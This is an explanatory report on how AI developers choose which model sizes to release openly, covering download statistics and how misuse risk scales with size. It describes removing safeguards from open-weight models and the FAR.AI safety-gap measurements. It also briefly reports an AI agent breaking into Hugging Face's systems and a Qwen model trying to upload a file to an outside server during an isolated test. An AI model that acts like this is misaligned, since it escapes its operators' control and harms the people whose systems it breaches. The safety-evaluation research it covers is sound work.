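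Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* also gives a political reason. It argues that without strong open models, the skill to train and run AI could end up in a few laboratories, leaving everyone else less able to understand or govern the technology. Mark Zuckerberg has made a similar argument for Meta, saying that a small number of companies should not control advanced AI, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. This argument seems to apply as much to Muse Wonder, which is more capable and closed, as to Muse Spark, so Meta must be weighing it against something else.

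The analyst firm Constellation Research argues in *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* that Meta returned to open weights because the cost of running models has surged, large companies want control over the models they use, and selling tokens no longer looks like such good business. These reasons are the firm's inferences, and they would explain why Meta gave up on keeping Spark closed, but not why it still charges for Wonder.

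Alibaba and Meta could both be publishing every model except the one that earns the most. This pattern fits Qwen3, Qwen3.6, Qwen4 and Muse, but not Qwen3.8. It also fits OpenAI and Google if their closed models count.

### Safety as a reason

The safety reasons developers give for their current model families are mostly reasons to publish. OpenAI argued from marginal risk that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most tests an existing open model came close even to a version of gpt-oss-120b that OpenAI had fine-tuned for harm. Thinking Machines made a comparable marginal-risk argument for both Inkling models.

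Neither company promises to publish every model it makes. Thinking Machines writes that it based its decision on Inkling's distance from the frontier, and that its approach will have to change as its models get closer. It intends to choose "the most open option the evidence supports" and to widen access only when the evidence allows. It says it hasn't yet settled what evidence would justify the next step or what would stop it. Thinking Machines could therefore release a small future Inkling model openly and keep a large one hosted for safety reasons. To outsiders, this would look the same as Alibaba's arrangement, which is commercial.

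Safety may have played a part in Alibaba's decision about Qwen4-Max. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*, a Bloomberg report, says Alibaba added stronger security measures after several incidents raised concern about the cyber risks of open-weight models. Stan recounts that three weeks before the launch, the AI company Cohere said the open Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. For Qwen4-Max, Alibaba removed training data meant to build attack skills and kept data on finding and fixing software flaws. It also added training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

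Alibaba may have kept the weights closed because of these worries, but the evidence is weak. Cohere's complaint concerned a 125B model, not the 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship, and Alibaba was still promising to publish small Qwen4 models. The measures also don't depend on hosting the model. Knowledge that a developer leaves out of the training data is missing from the downloaded copy too, so filtering is, if anything, more useful for weights that the developer intends to release. Commercial motives would explain the decision just as well, and Alibaba had acted on those before.

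### Telling a safety delay from a production delay

When a developer publishes one size and says that another will follow, outsiders can get some idea of the reason for the delay from what the developer tests or changes in the meantime. A production delay lasts until the model is finished, whereas a delay for safety lasts until someone is satisfied with the results of a review, which the model could in principle fail.

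OpenAI had finished the full GPT-2 model before it released the smallest one, and held the full model back over safety concerns. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B after the smaller Llama 3 models because it was still training it, not because of the safety tests it ran later. Meta had finished Llama 2 34B but said it delayed the release because it hadn't done enough red-teaming. That was a safety reason, though it had more to do with Meta's schedule than with any known danger.

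Alibaba seems to have delayed releasing the weights of Qwen3.8-Max because it was still working on the model, or possibly for marketing reasons. It described the model as "continuously evolving" when it previewed it in July. It launched the commercial service on 3 August, and Quartz (2026) reported that it planned to release the weights the following week. Alibaba attached no condition to that date and gave no sign that it was waiting for a review to finish, although a review with a fixed deadline could still find a problem.

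Muse Spark is harder to classify. Meta was already selling access to version 1.2 in early August, so the model was ready for customers. Meta said that same month that it would open the weights, and it released them about ten weeks later. In between, it gave the model more safety training because people would be able to modify it and run it outside Meta's controls. Meta also says the model passed release criteria based on its safety framework. On this evidence, at least part of the delay was for safety.

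But Mint also reports that Meta did engineering work for the open version, adapting it to Apple's computers and writing faster low-level code for NVIDIA and AMD chips. Nobody outside the company can say which job took longest. It would help to know whether Meta had to fix anything it found in its review, and whether it would have kept the weights closed if the model had failed.

Thinking Machines published Inkling-Small after the larger Inkling, most likely because it finished the smaller model later. Axios reported in July that Inkling-Small's weights would come out "after testing", which could mean checks for dangerous capabilities, for bugs or for quality. The company later reported running safety tests on Inkling-Small, including versions it had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, but it ran the same kinds of tests on Inkling. Danger probably didn't decide the order, since the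 larger model would then have been more likely to wait, unless Thinking Machines thought that being cheaper to run made the smaller one riskier. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* puts the two almost level on a general index of ability, at 40 and 41 points, so the company can't have assumed that the smaller one was harmless either.

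## How does the choice of sizes affect who downloads, runs and modifies the models?

People mostly download small open-weight models, which they can run on their own computers. They mostly use the large ones through hosting companies, so download counts leave out much of that use. Volunteers and companies compress and adapt the published weights, which changes what hardware a model needs.

### Downloads by size

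*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked downloads of about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, now the main website for sharing model weights, from November 2023 to March 2026. About 75% of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and models with 7 to 9 billion alone made up a third.

This is partly because developers release far more small models than large ones, as The ATOM Project's *Relative Adoption Metric (RAM)* points out. Comparing only the ten most downloaded models in each size class removes much of that effect. The medians below are calculated from Lambert and Brand's lists for 23 May 2026.

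| Total parameters | Most downloaded model | Its downloads | Median of the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1B | Qwen3-0.6B | 108M | 19M |
| 1–5B | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 207M | 61M |
| 7–9B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 152M | 51M |
| 10–50B | gpt-oss-20b | 68M | 22M |
| 50–100B | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 22M | 6M |
| 100–250B | gpt-oss-120b | 38M | 5M |
| Over 250B | DeepSeek-R1 | 25M | 10M |

Small models are still downloaded the most, but downloads don't fall steadily with size. Models between 50B and 250B parameters are the least popular, perhaps because people who have to pay for a server anyway would rather run the strongest model they can get. The exception is gpt-oss-120b, which fits on a single data-centre GPU and has six times the downloads of the next most popular model in its class.

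Hugging Face's own figures are more skewed toward small models. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), models under 1B account for 83% of all-time downloads and models over 100B for 1%. But these figures cover every kind of model, including all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers for search programs and had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. Lambert and Brand leave such models out, so their figures are more useful for judging what happens to a family of language models.

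Most users still download small models, but a minority has moved to very large ones. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models of all kinds, from June 2020 to August 2025. The mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million.

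Quantization and mixture-of-experts designs helped that minority. Among the most popular models, quantized ones rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025, and mixture-of-experts models rose from 0.4% to 1.6%.

### Adjusting for size

Raw downloads favour developers of small models, so Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM). It compares a model with others of similar size at the same age:

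RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

Here D is the number of times people have downloaded model m in the t days since its release. C₁₀ is the tenth-highest download count among leading models in the same size class b, also t days after release. A score above 1 means the model has more downloads than the tenth-place model. Lambert and Brand use tenth place instead of the average because one very popular model in the 1–5B class can raise that class's average about tenfold.

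Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family shows the difference this makes. These are the figures 60 days after each model's release, with the tenth-place column worked out from the other two:

| Model | Downloads | Tenth place in its class | RAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.3M | 1.5M | 4.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 12.7M | 1.5M | 8.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 3.2M | 0.5M | 6.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.2M | 0.7M | 5.7 |

The 4B model has more downloads than either of the two largest models but the lowest score, because the score allows for the fact that small models usually get many downloads. The 35B model ranks first in both downloads and score. It has only 3 billion active parameters, so it is fast for its size, and a quantized copy fits on one good graphics card.

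RAM can mislead when a model is new. DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, had 648,000 downloads after 90 days and a RAM score of 0.59, which looks like a failure. Within the next three months, its total downloads reached 16 million. Either many people adopted it late or somebody's software started downloading it repeatedly, and RAM can't be used to tell which.

### Why downloads are a poor count of users

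Hugging Face's public download counter records requests for certain files. Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* explains that one person or automated process can produce many downloads, and that some file formats cause double counting. Software developers often test their code with programs that download a model again on every run, and they prefer a small model because it loads quickly. vLLM's automated tests, for example, download OPT-125M, the smallest model in Meta's 2022 family, though hardly anyone uses it for anything else.

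Researchers correct for this in different ways. Longpre and colleagues used data in which Hugging Face counts at most one download of each model per user per day. For their main analysis, they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old. Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes from their older data. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, mentions spikes of more than 10 million downloads for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

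Download totals depend heavily on the counting method. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) reported more than 500 million downloads in 2025 for Llama 3.1 and 3.2 alone, while Lambert and Brand counted 476 million for all Llama models up to March 2026. Rankings and large differences within one dataset are therefore more reliable than any single total.

Download counts understate the use of large models, because a hosting company can download a model once, keep a copy and serve thousands of customers from it. Figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models, give some idea of how much use the counts miss. @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026) lists the models that processed the most tokens there in June 2026, based on a report by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. The top five were all open-weight models. They included Tencent's Hy3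 (295 billion parameters) and Meituan's LongCat-2.0 (1.6 trillion), which are both too large to run on an ordinary computer.

Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data because its customers are a limited group and the figures favour models that have no API elsewhere. The data also omits any use of models on people's own machines. But the difference between OpenRouter's figures and download counts is too large for these biases to explain fully.

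Most users of the largest open models depend on a hosting company that can monitor them or cut them off, although they can move to a competitor. The developer can keep some control over hosts through its licence. Moonshot requires companies that offer Kimi K3, or fine-tuning of it, to others to sign a commercial agreement, according to Assodigitale's *Laguna S2.1, Inkling e Kimi K3 rilanciano i modelli open*. Such a condition would give a developer much less control over the use of a 4B model, because its users don't need a host.

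In Mozilla's developer survey, 51% of developers using open models had got them into a finished product, compared with 63% of those using closed models, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). Mozilla attributes the gap more to a lack of trust and of tools for running the models than to the models' ability.

### What happened to Qwen3 after publication

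Alibaba published Qwen3 in eight sizes in April 2025. Thirteen months later, seven of them were in Lambert and Brand's top-ten lists by downloads. The eighth, a 30B model, would have needed 15.5 million downloads to make a list. The memory figures below cover only the weights.

| Size | Downloads of the original version | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 108M | 1.2 GB | 0.3 GB |
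| 1.7B | 39.4M | 3.4 GB | 0.9 GB |
| 4B | 46.3M | 8 GB | 2 GB |
| 8B | 63M | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| 14B | 17.1M | 28 GB | 7 GB |
| 32B | 34.1M | 64 GB | 16 GB |
| 235B | 4.4M | 470 GB | 118 GB |

Many people want compressed copies because they can often run on a lower class of hardware, as the last column shows. The 32B model needs a data-centre GPU at 16 bits, but at four bits it fits on a 24 GB gaming graphics card. Four-bit compression also makes the 8B model small enough for an ordinary laptop and reduces the number of 80 GB GPUs the 235B model needs from six to two. Each model loses some accuracy when compressed.

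The developer publishes some compressed versions itself. Its 8-bit version of a later 235B model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, had 3.5 million downloads, nearly as many as the original 235B. Outsiders make far more compressed versions than the developer does. The AI Wire reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models of all generations to GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers, of which Alibaba's Qwen team published 54.

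Some of these repackagers get more downloads than the developers do. Longpre and colleagues found that lmstudio-community, an account that publishes converted models, received 16.4% of downloads of models that appeared on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek and 4.6% for Qwen. Together with two similar groups, it had over 22%. A developer's own download count can therefore leave out many of the model's users, who depend on someone else to have converted it properly.

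People also compress models that are already very small. The ten most downloaded models of that year included 4-bit copies of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 0.5B.

Fine-tuned versions are harder to count. Hugging Face found 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models by the summer of 2026, with between 180 and 210 more appearing each day, according to Constellation Research. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 at about the same time, according to Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google*. Lambert and Brand count more strictly, leaving out conversions to formats such as GGUF and anything with five downloads or fewer. By their count, 69% of new derivatives in February 2026 were based on Qwen models.

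These totals are for whole families, so they don't show directly which sizes people modify most. The evidence suggests it is the small ones. Fine-tuning a model usually takes more memory than running it, so most hobbyists and university groups can't fine-tune large models. Lambert and Brand also contrast Qwen with DeepSeek, which publishes mainly very large models. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 processed up to 75.6% of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter in June 2025, but far fewer people built on them than on Qwen.

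Companies do much of the modifying of the largest models. Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* reports that most American open models with more than 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones. Some were fine-tuned, and others were only quantized or converted for particular hardware. The chip maker AMD uploaded many of these conversions, which help it promote its processors.

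Qwen's popularity does not extend to hosted use. None of the five most used models on OpenRouter in June 2026 was a Qwen model, though OpenRouter's figures exclude use on Alibaba's own cloud.

### What a full range of sizes does for a developer

A family with many sizes lets a customer begin with a small model and move to a larger one without starting over. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, describes developers going from a small model on their own machine to a large hosted one in the same family. Models in a family usually share a prompt format, so a program written for the 4B version needs little change to work with the 32B one. The customer still has to retest it, because a prompt that works on a large model may fail on a small one.

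A shared licence also makes it easier to move between sizes, since a company's lawyers need to read it only once. But a developer may license its models differently. Mistral's small Ministral 3 models come under Apache 2.0, while Mistral Medium 3.5 has special conditions based on a company's revenue, according to Tech.eu.

Wide use can lead to wider use, because people write guides and conversion tools for the models they already use, which makes those models easier for others to adopt. The AI Wire reports that Hugging Face attributes Qwen's position to its regular releases and Apache 2.0 licence as well as its range of sizes. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models of 8B or less received about as many downloads as all the models of Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Z.ai together.

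However, releasing a model in a range of sizes isn't enough to get it widely adopted. Google published Gemma 3 in four sizes from 1B to 27B, and Lambert and Brand found that its adoption stagnated compared with Qwen's. OpenAI published only two sizes of gpt-oss, and each became the most downloaded model in its class. A range of sizes probably helps a developer that already has good models and keeps updating them.

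### What users lose when a size is missing

Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Z.ai publish almost no models below 70 billion parameters, according to The AI Wire. Someone who likes these models but has only a laptop must either pay a host and send it their data or choose another developer's model. Compression rarely solves this, because a 300-billion-parameter model takes up 150 GB even at four bits per parameter.

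A developer can fill a gap in its range of sizes with other companies' models. DeepSeek fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The 32B version, based on Qwen, had 24.7 million downloads by May 2026, almost exactly as many as R1 itself. Evidently many people wanted a model like R1 that was small enough for them to run.

A missing middle size matters most to people whose hardware could run it but not the next size up. Meta never released the general-purpose Llama 2 34B, so users had to choose between 13B and 70B. At four bits per weight, the 13B model takes up 6.5 GB and the 70B takes up 35 GB, while the 34B would have needed 17 GB. Someone with a 24 GB graphics card had to either run the 13B model and leave much of the memory unused, or compress the 70B model so much that it lost much of its accuracy.

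Meta dropped the small sizes with Llama 4, whose smallest model has 109 billion parameters. People who wanted a small Llama kept using the old ones, and Llama 3.1 8B was still the most downloaded model in its class a year later. Meta's models had also fallen out of OpenRouter's monthly top ten of open models by August 2025. The lack of small sizes can't explain that, because customers of a hosting service don't need a model to be small.

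When a developer doesn't release the weights of its largest model, users can reach that model only through the developer's API, and they lose it if the service stops, which can happen quickly. @IT reports that on 12 June 2026 an American export order required Anthropic to stop offering Claude Fable 5, a closed model, to foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

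An AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, and the company's staff wanted help analysing the attack code they had captured. Safeguards in the leading closed models blocked their requests, so they used a quantized copy of GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from Z.ai, on their own servers.

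## Does misuse risk rise with model size?

Within a model family, larger models usually contain more knowledge about dangerous subjects, so someone who gets past their safeguards can gain more from them. Size is a much worse guide to risk when comparing models from different developers or years, because a new small model can match a large one from the year before. Some kinds of misuse don't need a strong model, and for those a small one running unseen on a home computer may be the bigger worry.

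### The capability argument and the access argument

The capability argument holds that a family's largest models are the most dangerous. It has three premises:

1. A larger model can do more than a smaller one, in harmful fields as well as harmless ones.
2. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so its refusals don't limit what a determined user gets out of it.
3. People who want to do serious harm often fail because they lack knowledge or skill, and a more capable model can supply more of both.

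The access argument holds that the small models are more dangerous:

1. Far more people can run a small model than a large one.
2. They can run it on their own machines, where no company sees what they ask or can cut them off.
3. A small model is good enough for at least some harmful purposes.

All six premises could be true at once. The disagreement is about how they combine, which a rough formula makes clearer:

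expected harm = number of people who try × chance that each succeeds × damage per success

Misuse is more likely to succeed with a larger model, and may do more damage, but more people try it with a smaller one. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 people misuse a small model and 1% succeed, while 50 people misuse a large one and 10% succeed. The small model then leads to ten successes and the large one to five. But if the task is beyond the small model, nobody succeeds with it, however many try. So the answer depends on the type of harm, and on whether small models have become good enough to cause it.

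### What FAR.AI measured

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested the first two premises of the capability argument in July 2025. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 models from 1B to 405B parameters and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B, with and without their safeguards.

They measured the models' knowledge and willingness separately. Ideally, they would have asked the models realistic dangerous questions and had experts mark the answers, but they knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself help attackers.

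To test knowledge, the researchers used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless but close to dangerous subjects. Accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right. They counted as the model's answer whichever of the four options it gave the highest probability, so refusals couldn't lower its score.

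For willingness, they used 1,111 openly harmful requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber attacks. The compliance rate is the share of these that a model answers, according to an automated judge. They then combined the two measures:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

safety gap = effective dangerous capability without safeguards − effective dangerous capability with safeguards

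In an invented example, removing the safeguards from two models leaves their accuracy unchanged. The small model has an accuracy of 0.35, and its compliance rises from 0.2 to 0.9, so its safety gap is 0.35 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.245. The large model has an accuracy of 0.75, and its compliance rises from 0.1 to 0.9, so its gap is 0.75 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.60. Most of the difference comes from the large model's greater knowledge, since its gap would still be 0.525 if its compliance had also started at 0.2.

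The table below gives Dombrowski and colleagues' results for biology. They removed the safeguards in several ways, and the table covers one method that they applied to every model listed. The last two columns are calculated from their accuracy and compliance figures.

| Model | Accuracy without safeguards | Compliance with safeguards | Compliance without | Dangerous capability without | Safety gap |
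|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
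| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens with size, which is true between the smallest and largest models in each family but not at every step. The gap narrows at Llama 70B because the published version of that model refused less often than the others in its family. Qwen2.5 0.5B has a negative gap. The version Alibaba published already answered 74% of the harmful requests, so it had few safeguards to lose, and the altered copy had less knowledge and complied less often.

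The gap measures how much dangerous capability the safeguards were suppressing, so a model with a small gap can still be dangerous. Qwen2.5 1.5B has a gap of only 0.03, but its dangerous capability without safeguards is 0.53, the same as that of Llama 3.1 8B. For a release decision, the capability without safeguards is more useful than the gap. It rises fairly steadily with size until it levels off in the larger Qwen models.

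With safeguards on, Llama's smallest and largest models look almost equally harmless, at 0.01 and 0.03. A developer that tested only the published versions would miss nearly all the difference between them. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to estimate the gap before deciding how large a model to train.

Stronger refusals wouldn't necessarily change this. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted manipulative prompts somewhat better than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that users who host a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust.

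### How far to trust the numbers

Guessing makes the weak models look better than they are. With four options per question, a model that guesses at random scores about 0.25. We can correct for this by subtracting 0.25 from the accuracy and dividing by 0.75, so that pure guessing scores zero. On the computer security questions, the altered Llama 405B scored 0.62 and the 1B scored 0.35, a ratio of 1.8. After the correction, they score 0.49 and 0.13, a ratio of 3.7. In the invented example, the correction raises the large model's gap from 2.4 to 5.7 times the small one's.

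The measure also leaves out how good the answers are. On harmless trivia questions, removing the safeguards cut the 1B model's rating from 0.80 to 0.58, but the 405B's only from 0.97 to 0.92. A small model may agree to help with something dangerous and then write nonsense, which would count as full compliance. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be too high if models answer dangerous questions worse than the harmless ones in the test.

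Both problems hide some of the advantage of large models, so they strengthen the capability argument. Compliance distorts comparisons between families in a different way. Qwen2.5 7B scores higher than Llama 405B, 0.74 against 0.68, only because its altered copy refused less often; its answers are less accurate. Refusals matter little to a patient attacker, who can repeat or reword a request. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model's occasional refusals hardly slowed the testers. Accuracy is therefore probably the better basis for comparing families.

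The study is also limited to two model families, and its Llama models come from three successive releases, so they differ in more than size. The models' safeguards were fairly ordinary, and models built to resist tampering might give different results. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) add in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* that their datasets are deliberately small and may not reveal everything a model can do.

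The study supports the premise that larger models in a family know more and that their refusals don't prevent users from getting this knowledge. Its biggest limitation is that multiple-choice questions test only knowledge, and someone who can pass an exam on viruses can't necessarily grow one. The study also involved no human users, so it doesn't show whether the extra knowledge would help someone cause harm.

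### Who can use a large model?

The access argument is right that most people can't run a very large model at home. But most people aren't trying to misuse one either, so it matters more what the likely attackers can do. Tse and colleagues divide potential users of an open-weight model into four tiers:

- **Ordinary users** run models with existing software and don't change the weights. They rely on ways around the safeguards that other people have published.
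- **Skilled developers** have a single server and use publicly available tools to fine-tune and edit models.
- **Professional teams** have enough engineers to fine-tune a model fully and build it into larger systems.
- **Well-resourced actors** have expertise, data, money and computing power comparable to those of an AI developer.

Tse and colleagues think the largest models mainly help the well-resourced, because running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of hardware and expertise. This agrees with the access argument, but they also describe how one tier of users can help another. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download, so the hard work has to be done only once per model. The difficulty of modifying a model therefore gives much less protection than it seems to, unless nobody who can do it wants to share the result.

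The hardware barrier is also lower than "well-resourced" suggests. FAR.AI altered Llama 405B on one server with eight H100 GPUs. The framework assigns that kind of equipment to skilled developers, though FAR.AI's staff know more than most of them. At four bits per parameter, the server's 640 GB of GPU memory can hold a one-trillion-parameter model (500 GB) but not Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max (1,200 GB).

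An attacker doesn't need to own a server to use these models, because developers sell access at prices few criminals would find an obstacle. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates what its tests would cost at the developers' advertised prices. One long attempt at breaking into a simulated company network, using 100 million tokens, would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The same attempt with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus models cost roughly $85.

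These prices are for hosted models, though, and a host can monitor its customers. Someone who wants more privacy can rent GPUs and load the weights, which costs more. The cloud company normally wouldn't read the prompts, but it would have a payment record and know that the customer was using its processors. Renting therefore removes much of the difference in who can run large and small models, but less of the difference in who can run them without leaving a trace.

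A blog post on jyn.dev says that GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3, shows that cheap models capable of dangerous hacking are now available to anyone. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Flash has 320 billion parameters. At four bits per parameter, these take up 160 GB, so running the model would require at least three 80 GB GPUs to leave room for working memory. "Anyone" must therefore mean anyone who rents a server or finds a host, which is still a lot of people. Flash's larger predecessor, GLM-5.2, also attracted criminals. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing it in the month of its release. These discussions don't prove that anyone used the model successfully, but the hackers were clearly interested despite its size.

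Compression slightly further weakens the premise that hardware requirements limit access to large models. FAR.AI tested the altered Llama 405B in eight-bit form, and it still had the highest biology accuracy in the study. But even at four bits, the weights of a 405B model take up about 200 GB, so the largest models still need data-centre hardware.

The four tiers combine skill, staff and money, which don't always go together. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* separates six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organizational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. A model's size mostly affects how much money and infrastructure someone needs. A trained microbiologist with a laptop might get more out of a small model than a rich criminal group with no scientists gets out of a large one. The paper criticizes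 developers for often leaving assumptions about these attributes unstated when they evaluate a model. Developers who claim a model is too small to be dangerous need to state those assumptions.

### When a small model matches a larger one

Both arguments use size as a stand-in for ability, but FAR.AI's own data suggest that size can be an unreliable guide. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, released in September 2024, is about a twelfth of the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released two months earlier. The Qwen model scored 0.61 on the computer security questions, and the Llama model scored 0.62. In biology the scores were 0.81 and 0.85. The larger model was well ahead only in chemistry, with 0.73 against 0.61.

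In August 2025, the research institute Epoch AI found that the best models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the strongest models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. The table shows some of the scores behind this comparison. GPQA Diamond consists of very hard science questions with four options each, and MMLU-Pro covers a wider range of subjects.

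| Model | Released | Parameters | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 8B | 26 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | September 2024 | 33B | 47 | 70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed) | October 2024 | Undisclosed | 60 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | May 2025 | 8B | 61 | 74 |
| Hunyuan 4B | August 2025 | 4B | 61 | 52 |

In July 2024 an 8B model did little better than guessing on GPQA Diamond. Ten months later, another 8B model matched the score of one of the best closed models of the previous autumn. It had been trained on output from DeepSeek's much larger R1, which reasons at length before answering.

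The 4B model equals it on the science questions but falls far behind on MMLU-Pro, where it scores only slightly higher than the old Llama model. A very small model may not be able to store as many facts, however well it reasons. Its developer may also have tuned it for certain tests. Epoch AI warns that small open models are more likely to be tuned this way, so they may be further behind in real use than their scores suggest. If limited storage is the reason, small models will catch up sooner on harmful tasks that depend on reasoning than on those that depend on specialist facts.

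A model's abilities can also change while its size stays the same. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 through further training, without replacing the underlying model. According to Axios, this training included practice at finding software vulnerabilities. Z.ai reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

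Z.ai's model did less well on ExploitGym, a harder test, where it solved 105 of the 869 tasks within a two-hour limit, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Even so, Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* discusses how "such a small model" could match the leading public American ones, and suggests that the simplest explanation is Z.ai's skill. A rule based on parameter count would have missed the extra training, although Z.ai was worried enough by the result to delay releasing the weights.

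### How far open models trail on cyber tasks

Closed models still lead open ones in hacking ability, by about six months or less. In the first of two comparisons, AISI gave open models and older closed ones 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. The open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it.

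AISI also tested the models on simulated networks, where they had to plan and carry out a whole attack. One attack has 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

CAISI independently rated GLM-5.2's cyber ability as similar to Claude Opus 4.6's, which Anthropic released four months earlier, in February 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in October 2026. That estimate uses an index of about fifteen benchmarks, which Epoch AI says mostly measure how well a model can build programs that exploit security flaws.

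| Tester | Open model | Test | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Its own cyber evaluations | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | About fifteen benchmarks | 6–7 months |

The estimates agree fairly well given that the testers used different tasks, but they may all be somewhat too high or too low. AISI didn't adjust its set-up to get the most out of the open models, so it may have underrated them. Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively, which would make the real lag longer. AISI also considers its network result weaker than its short-task result because it has fewer networks to test on and those networks have no active defenders.

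AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for models released through most of 2025, so by its measure the lag seems to have shrunk. It declined to predict whether open models would also catch up with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026.

These lags are for the strongest open models, which are large. Epoch AI's gaming-card result suggests that small models follow some months later, though it comes from general tests in 2025 and may not hold for hacking. If it roughly holds, a developer can't permanently classify its 8B or 30B models as safe to publish. Models of a size that was harmless in one generation could, within a year or two, have abilities that only the best closed models once had.

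### Harms that need ability and harms that need volume or privacy

A model's ability matters most for harms such as writing exploits. When a software company publishes a security fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw, then attack people who haven't installed the fix. This used to require scarce experts. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox security fixes to the model Mythos Preview, which built working exploits from eight of them on its own. With their safeguards off, Anthropic's publicly available models could also build exploits, but fewer.

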